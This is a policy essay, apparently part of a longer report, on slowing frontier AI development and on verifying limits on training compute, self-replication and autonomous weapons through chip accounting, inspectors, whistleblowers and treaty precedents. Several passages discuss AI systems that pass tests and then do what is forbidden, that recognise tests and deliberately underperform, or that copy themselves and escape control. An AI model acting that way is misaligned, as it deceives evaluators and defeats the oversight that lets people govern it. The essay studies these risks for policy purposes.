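The delay is small because the company keeps working with its previous model. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one. During a 60-day wait, the company does as much research with the old model as it would have done in 40 days with the new one, so it loses 20 days. Over six generations of models, it loses 120 days. If each model makes research only 1.2 times as fast, the company loses 10 days each time, or 60 in total.

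All the estimates in the table depend on one model, so their similarity is weak evidence that they are right. Lifland also generously assumed that the wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement, but Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities. A company could release ten versions in a row, each 5 per cent better than the last by some measure, and gain 63 per cent in total without making a significant step. To prevent this, the law would have to require that each model be compared with the last one that completed a wait.

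Amodei hoped that slowing down might give safety research "an extra year or two". On these figures, a 60-day wait would provide far less time than that, although an agency could lengthen it. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap would slow work with both old and new models, but inspectors would need to know how each company was using its chips.

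### The case for prohibition

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning. People who take this position can accept most of today's AI, because a ban on superintelligence would not affect translation software, medical AI or ordinary chatbots.

Their best argument is that narrow limits work only while people are better than AI at finding loopholes. The draft rule on self-replication needs testers who can design a network that the model can't recognize as a test, and inspectors who can find every copy. A system far more capable than the testers might pass every test and then do what the rule forbids, and by then it would be too late for an improved rule to help.

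In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. Slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour doesn't help much, so the driver should stop. Häggström calculates that a 14-day wait for each of six model generations would give humanity at most 84 more days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop even if its competitors don't.

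Lifland's proposal relies more on diplomacy. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks learning to build superintelligence safely will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China.

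Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because of AI's benefits and the risk that authoritarian states would build it first. A prohibition would also need a capability threshold set below superintelligence, because by the time a model passed a test for superintelligence, someone would already have built what the law forbids. Governments would then argue about how to measure capability, as they do with narrower limits.

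The case for prohibition would strengthen if there were evidence that models regularly hide their abilities from testers, or if serious incidents occurred at companies that had followed all the recommended safeguards. It would weaken if auditors could reliably find flaws in models more capable than themselves. Researchers can test this by deliberately training a harmful behaviour into a strong model and seeing how often a separate team discovers it.

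### The case against limits

Opponents make separate arguments about who writes the rules and who ignores them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture means companies shape rules to serve their own interests.

People who want strict regulation share some of this suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the dangers of commercial competition but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that supervisors inside banks have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. When Amodei proposed his evaluators in September, they had no such power behind them. Unlike Sacks' argument for leaving companies alone,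 Karpf's therefore supports rules that governments write and enforce.

The waiting period is poorly suited to capturing a market, because it applies to whoever has just built the best model and gives competitors time to catch up. Testing costs are a better reason for suspicion, because small companies can least afford them. The critics would be right if small companies left the market mainly because of the rules while the largest companies carried on much as before.

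The argument about rivals is stronger. If the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind the American ones, AISI's 2025 estimate for open-weight models in general, a 126-day delay could use up between half and all of the American lead. Häggström considers that delay far too short, but someone who mainly fears China could consider it too long.

Amodei replies that the United States can take reasonable precautions because it has other ways to slow China down, such as limits on chip exports. The effect of a one-sided limit also depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American progress. Some companies train models on the answers of stronger ones, which is called distillation. If Chinese developers make much of their progress this way, slower American progress would slow them too, and the gap might hardly change. If they progress independently, a one-sided limit would erase most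 of the American lead. Researchers could test how dependent they are by comparing how quickly Chinese models improve before and after American companies hold back a release.

### The case for resilience

A third group would put less effort into limiting AI and more into preparing for its effects. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should make society more resilient. They warned that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a small number of systems.

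Repairing software flaws still works when a limit fails. It protects a hospital from an AI that has escaped, from a criminal who tells an AI to attack, and from a hacker who doesn't use AI. It also leaves an escaped copy fewer machines to spread to. Nobody would have to agree on a definition or trust another government.

Resilience is least useful against recursive self-improvement. Better passwords at a hospital don't control research inside an AI company, and a society can't prepare for abilities that nobody has seen yet. A city may also be hard to protect from thousands of cheap drones that jamming can't stop.

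Preparation takes time, so some supporters of resilience also want slower development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, paused the company's model training because of the Hugging Face break-in. He later said that developers might have to slow down to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", Axios reported.

The most useful evidence would be how long defenders take to repair a newly discovered flaw, compared with how long attackers take to use it. If AI speeds up repairs more than attacks, governments can rely more on resilience. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems with the help of staff it moved to security during its training delay. A rich company can evidently repair a lot in a few weeks when it makes security a priority, but few hospitals or town councils have engineers to spare.

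## Could such limits be checked, and would rivals keep them?

Inspectors could probably learn to check limits on large AI training runs within a few years, because such runs need buildings full of specialised chips. Limits on autonomous weapons and self-copying AI are much harder to check, since the forbidden thing may be a setting in a drone's software or a file on a disk. Even with good checks, rival governments will keep an agreement only if each believes the others will too.

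### What an inspector could observe

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on projects that use thousands of high-end AI chips for several months, including the development of frontier models. Such projects are hard to hide because they need a lot of electricity and large buildings, which satellites can photograph.

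Autonomous weapons are much harder to spot, because often only the software makes a drone autonomous. An inspector who examined that software would not know if the army replaced it the next day. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this the software update problem.

A copied model is even harder to find. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests, for example, would fit on a memory stick. Autonomous learning may leave even less evidence, because a small change to a model takes little computing power. Harack and colleagues think such changes are nearly impossible to control fully once the weights have spread widely.

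They also estimated which kinds of agreement governments could check in 2025, and which they could check after five years of serious work.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on what data centres compute | No | Yes |
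| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed conditions that would make checking harder, such as developers being able to split a training run across many small data centres at little cost. This makes their conclusion that limits on data centres could be checked more convincing. But if governments started work on these checks in 2027, they might not finish until 2032, and AI could be doing most AI research before then.

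### Counting chips

Chip accounting would start at the factories. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so a treaty could require them to report every chip they make and who bought it. Owners would declare where their chips are. Inspectors would visit these sites to compare the chips with the sales records, look for signs of tampering and install cameras.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says these visits could begin almost immediately with current technology. MIRI is a Berkeley research institute that expects powerful AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it under present conditions.

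Suppose a country has bought 1 million chips. It declares 960,000 of them and can prove that it scrapped or resold another 25,000. The missing 15,000 are only 1.5 per cent of the total, but they would be enough for a secret project of the size that Baker and colleagues want to detect. The records therefore have to be very accurate, which is difficult for chips that changed hands before the treaty began.

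Chips could also help prove their location. A server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and timings from several servers can narrow down the location. But a skilled attacker could extract the secret key that identifies the chip and send the reply from somewhere else. MIRI thinks chips need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on this method.

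Chip accounting works much less well against small experiments. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind the open-weight models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips to develop. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every group of chips that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so a secret team would still need a lot of chips to find out which of its ideas work at that scale.

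### Checking what the chips do

The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. An owner who claims only to be running existing models has to prove it, preferably without showing inspectors any code, weights or data.

In one method, the data centre logs every computing job and gives inspectors a short code calculated from each log. The code doesn't reveal the log's contents, but changing the log would change the code, so the owner can't secretly rewrite the log later. Inspectors then rerun randomly chosen jobs on a computer that both sides trust. If 1 job in 1,000 is forbidden, rerunning 1,000 random jobs gives a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one, and rerunning 3,000 gives a 95 per cent chance.

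An owner could leave the forbidden jobs out of the log, so inspectors also need evidence from the hardware. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to get it.

| Check | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | The chip keeps a protected record of what it ran | Gives the most detailed view | A state may tamper with its chips or distrust the supplier, and old chips may need replacing |
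| Taps on the connections between chips | A device that both sides have examined compares the data passing through with the declared work | Some versions fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors check whether the declared jobs account for the computing that took place | Fits existing chips | Inspectors need separate trusted computers and better ways to estimate honest power use |

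Engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested many of these devices. Baker and colleagues expect that, until engineers make substantial progress, a determined state could get around all three checks.

Governments in a hurry could try cruder methods. In a large training run, chips must exchange a lot of data, so inspectors could unplug some of the cables between them. They could also wipe the chips' memory every few minutes to destroy a half-trained model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests both, but its author knew of no prototype that was good enough to catch cheating.

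Neither the United States nor China is likely to trust a verification device that the other designed alone. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. The American think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare such measures.

### Inspectors inside companies

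A limit on self-improvement may depend on whether a person or an AI designed an experiment, which is hard to tell from electricity use. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question staff and read internal messages, code and records of chip use, but they couldn't change anything. This needs no new technology. The article notes a domestic precedent in the United States, which has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

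However, the inspectors would learn a rival's most valuable secrets. Few governments would volunteer secrets that their companies spend so much to protect, even if states can already steal them fairly easily, as the AI Frontiers commentary argues.

Secrecy causes difficulties even between two American organisations. When Anthropic removed evidence from METR's October assessment, METR kept the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. A treaty could give inspectors the same right. They could then publish a conclusion without revealing the secrets behind it, but the other government would have to trust that conclusion without seeing the evidence. Harack and colleagues propose reducing the need for trust with a data centre that both sides have inspected, where software could test a model without revealing its contents to either side's staff.

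Companies can test parts of this before any treaty exists. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to verify safety practices and report incidents. The evaluators would have access comparable to that of its own risk staff.

Inspectors also need to know which research to look for, because a company could relabel a forbidden experiment as product development. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. They would largely ignore activities that use little computing power. Their definition would be harder to evade but would also restrict some harmless research.

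### Whistleblowers

Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most useful for finding secret projects. Whistleblowers need a safe way to report, protection from retaliation and a good reason to take the risk. The US financial regulator pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could add asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Governments could set up such a programme quickly, but it might attract few reports from a state that punishes disloyalty severely.

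A programme like this works best against large projects. If each person on a secret project has a 1 in 500 chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 500 staff has a 63 per cent chance of exposure that year. With 50 staff, the chance is about 10 per cent. Automated research would weaken this check because fewer people would know about each project.

### Test files and strike logs for weapons

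Many armies already test weapons before using them. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes the American procedure, in which lawyers check whether a weapon can comply with the laws of war and engineers test its hardware and software. A treaty could require every autonomous weapon to have a file listing its permitted targets, its limits on time and area, and how often it chose the wrong target in tests. Inspectors could then take a drone from a depot and compare its software with the version in the file.

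Few armies would agree to such inspections, because an inspector who opened a drone could also learn how well it resists jamming. Harack and colleagues consider such objections the main obstacle to checking whether countries follow rules on weapons.

Some rules on hardware would be easier to check. Anyone who finds the wreckage of a drone can see whether it had an antenna. Ukraine found Russian drones without one, which nobody could have steered. A treaty could require every long-range drone to carry a radio receiver so that people could call it off. But an army could comply and still never call a drone off, or it could let another computer send the orders.

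Strike logs would record what a weapon detected, why its software chose the target and who launched it. Armies would not share these logs during a war, but each day they could hand over short codes calculated from them, as a data centre could, and then release the logs after the war. Comparing the logs with the codes would reveal any later changes, but not a log that was false from the start.

This would work fairly well for a ship's gun, which is still there after it fires. An attack drone destroys its log when it explodes, and it can't transmit the log first if jamming has cut its link. For these drones, the most reliable record might be the settings the crew chose before launch.

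### Lists of copies and incident reports

Inspectors would need a list of approved copies to check a ban on unapproved copying. Developers could keep a powerful model's weights in a few secure data centres and record every copy they make. Harack and colleagues think checking limits on learning after release would probably require similar control of the weights. Inspectors could then compare each new version with the last one that people approved. These checks don't work for a model that anyone can download.

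Incident reports, perhaps sent through the planned US–China channel, cost little and need no new technology, but governments may not file them. World Health Organization members have to share information about disease outbreaks, but Harack and colleagues note that they have not done so consistently during major emergencies.

Other countries can at least check some reports of AI systems copying themselves. If an American company's AI agent copies itself to a server in Singapore, investigators there may find the files. If the company hadn't reported the copy, it would then have to explain why.

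### Why limits on computing power erode

A threshold based on computing power is convenient because regulators can apply it before anyone has tested the model. A widely used threshold is 10^26 total operations in a training run. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, had used fewer operations than that, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

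Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. For the cost of running open-weight models that reach a fixed score on hard science questions, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimated a fall of about 3.2-fold a year through better methods alone, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 6.8. If training improves at similar rates, the computing needed to match today's model would shrink as follows.

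| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 17% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 3.2-fold | 31% | 10% | 3% |
| 1.5-fold | 67% | 44% | 30% |

At the sixfold rate, a developer that stayed just below the limit for two years could then build a model that would have needed 36 times the limit when the two years began.

Regulators can't rely on lowering the threshold on a fixed schedule, because progress is uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the measured gain came from one design change, the switch to the transformer, which is the basis of today's language models. The gain was also much smaller for small models. A threshold could therefore work for several years and then suddenly become far too high.

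Anthropic has recommended a training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a rule based only on 10^26 had failed to cover the Hugging Face incident. At the sixfold annual rate, better methods would cancel out the tenfold cut from 10^26 to 10^25 in about 15 months.

Computing thresholds also assume that a more capable model needs larger pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a huge amount of text. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws relied on this assumption just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

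OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed pretraining loss as one basis for common limits. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital reported that three Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability.

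Limiting only pretraining could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could create its own safety problems. Anthropic would instead combine tests of a finished model's abilities and of whether it can escape monitoring with measures of how much AI contributes to AI research.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests of a model's abilities are less reliable when the model can tell it is being tested. In November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports the model's safety tests, described more signs of this than before. Scher cites Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview among the evidence that testers lack reliable methods for such models.

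A low score is therefore hard to interpret, because testers may not know how often the model really tried. Suppose a model tested under the draft rule on self-replication fails to make a working copy in 100 attempts. If it tried every time, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true success rate is below about 3 per cent. If it held back in half of the attempts, only the other 50 count, and that limit rises to about 6 per cent. If it held back every time, testers learn nothing about its ability.

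A model can also score low because testers let it use too few tokens. AISI gave models a simulated hacking task that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and none completed it until they had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. A treaty would therefore have to set a minimum token budget for tests. Inspectors would also need evidence that a model can't influence by doing badly on purpose, such as records of the computing used to train it.

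### When does cheating pay?

In a simple model, a state complies with an agreement when:

**gain from cheating < chance of detection × loss if caught**

Suppose that secretly breaking a limit on AI research would be worth $25 billion to a state, and that other states would cut off chips and trade worth $100 billion if they found out. The state would expect to gain from cheating only if the chance of detection were below 25 per cent. At 20 per cent, its expected loss would be $20 billion, and at 70 per cent it would be $70 billion.

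Inspectors could catch 70 per cent of cheats by combining several weaker checks. Six independent checks, each with a 20 per cent chance of catching a cheat, would together have a 74 per cent chance (1 minus 0.8 to the power of 6). Baker and colleagues also recommend six kinds of check: three on hardware, plus interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. But a secret data centre would escape all three hardware checks, so the real chance could be much lower.

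To deter cheating, other governments also have to act on what they find. If they punish only half of the cheats they detect, a state with a 70 per cent chance of being caught has only a 35 per cent chance of being punished. A state that expected superintelligence to make it the dominant world power might accept almost any penalty. It might also expect to be too powerful to punish by the time anyone noticed.

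### What if each side expects the other to cheat?

The formula leaves out what the rival does. Each number in this table is the value of an outcome to one state, and one point is worth the same $25 billion that the state would gain by cheating. If both sides cheat, the agreement collapses and neither pays a penalty.

| The state's choice | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 3 | 0 |
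| Cheat with no risk of detection | 4 | 1 |
| Cheat with a 20% chance of detection | 3.2 | 1 |
| Cheat with a 70% chance of detection | 1.2 | 1 |

Whether the chance of detection is zero or 20 per cent, the two states are in the same prisoner's dilemma as competing AI companies, and they end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3.

At 70 per cent, the state does best to copy its rival. Complying is worth 3 points and cheating only 1.2 if the rival complies, but cheating is still better if the rival cheats. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together, though either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who expects the other to chase a hare will do the same.

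A state's fear that its rival will cheat can therefore destroy an agreement even when the inspections work. With these numbers, the state should comply only if it thinks its rival is more than about 36 per cent likely to comply. If a false intelligence report lowered its estimate from 60 to 30 per cent, the state would start cheating even though it preferred the agreement. Inspections that find no cheating are useful because they reassure each side that the other is complying.

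Even without inspectors, some limits may resemble a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating as long as the other does too. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that rogue AI would harm both the United States and China wherever it came from. This argument is most convincing for self-replication, since neither government gains much from an agent that escapes its owner's control. It is least convincing for autonomous weapons in wartime, when an army that gives them up may be at a disadvantage. Leaders have a reason to want limits on self-improvement if they don't expect to control the result, but those who do expect to control it will think the gains are worth cheating for.

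### Biological weapons and blinding lasers

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, using a network of supposedly civilian laboratories called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but learned much more about the programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain.

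Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the United States was running a secret programme too. If Soviet leaders shared this belief, they would have had a reason to cheat even if they preferred a world without such weapons.

AI has a similar problem, because permitted and forbidden research can use the same buildings, equipment and staff. The Soviet case also supports Scher's emphasis on whistleblowers, though it took 17 years for Pasechnik to come forward. Large AI projects should be easier to find than Soviet laboratories were, but small experiments may be harder.

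The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has no inspections, yet armies appear to have largely kept it. They gave up little, because they had other ways to disable a soldier. When the gain from cheating is that small, even a low chance of detection may be enough to deter it. A ban on releasing self-copying AI could work for the same reason, at least among governments. A ban on autonomous weapons probably couldn't work this way, because armies already depend on some of them.

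### Chemical and nuclear inspections

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit declared sites, test samples and compare each country's annual reports with trade records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that these overlapping checks make a secret programme hard to maintain, and proposes a similar system for computing power. By 2023, the convention's members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013, as the convention's own investigators later concluded.

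Members can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and that member may not refuse. Scher points out that no member has ever used this right. A government may fear exposing its sources or finding nothing. Regular visits to randomly chosen data centres might work better, since nobody has to make an accusation. Sampling is less useful for AI, because chemical weapons can leave traces in soil for years, but a deleted model may leave none.

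Nuclear inspections are a closer model for checking large training runs. Inspectors keep accounts of uranium and plutonium, which, like advanced chips, are physical, scarce and hard to make. But these accounts can miss whatever a country doesn't declare. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites, but they discovered its secret weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then agreed on rules that gave inspectors wider access. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, so AI inspectors would need similar access from the start.

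American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades, as the AI Frontiers commentary notes. They could do this without learning how to build a warhead, but someone who reads an AI company's code might learn how to build its AI.

Thresholds are also more stable for nuclear material than for AI. Inspectors have treated 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb for decades, but the computing power needed to match a particular AI model may fall by five-sixths in a year. An AI treaty would therefore need a technical body that could change the treaty's thresholds quickly, without waiting for every member to ratify each change.
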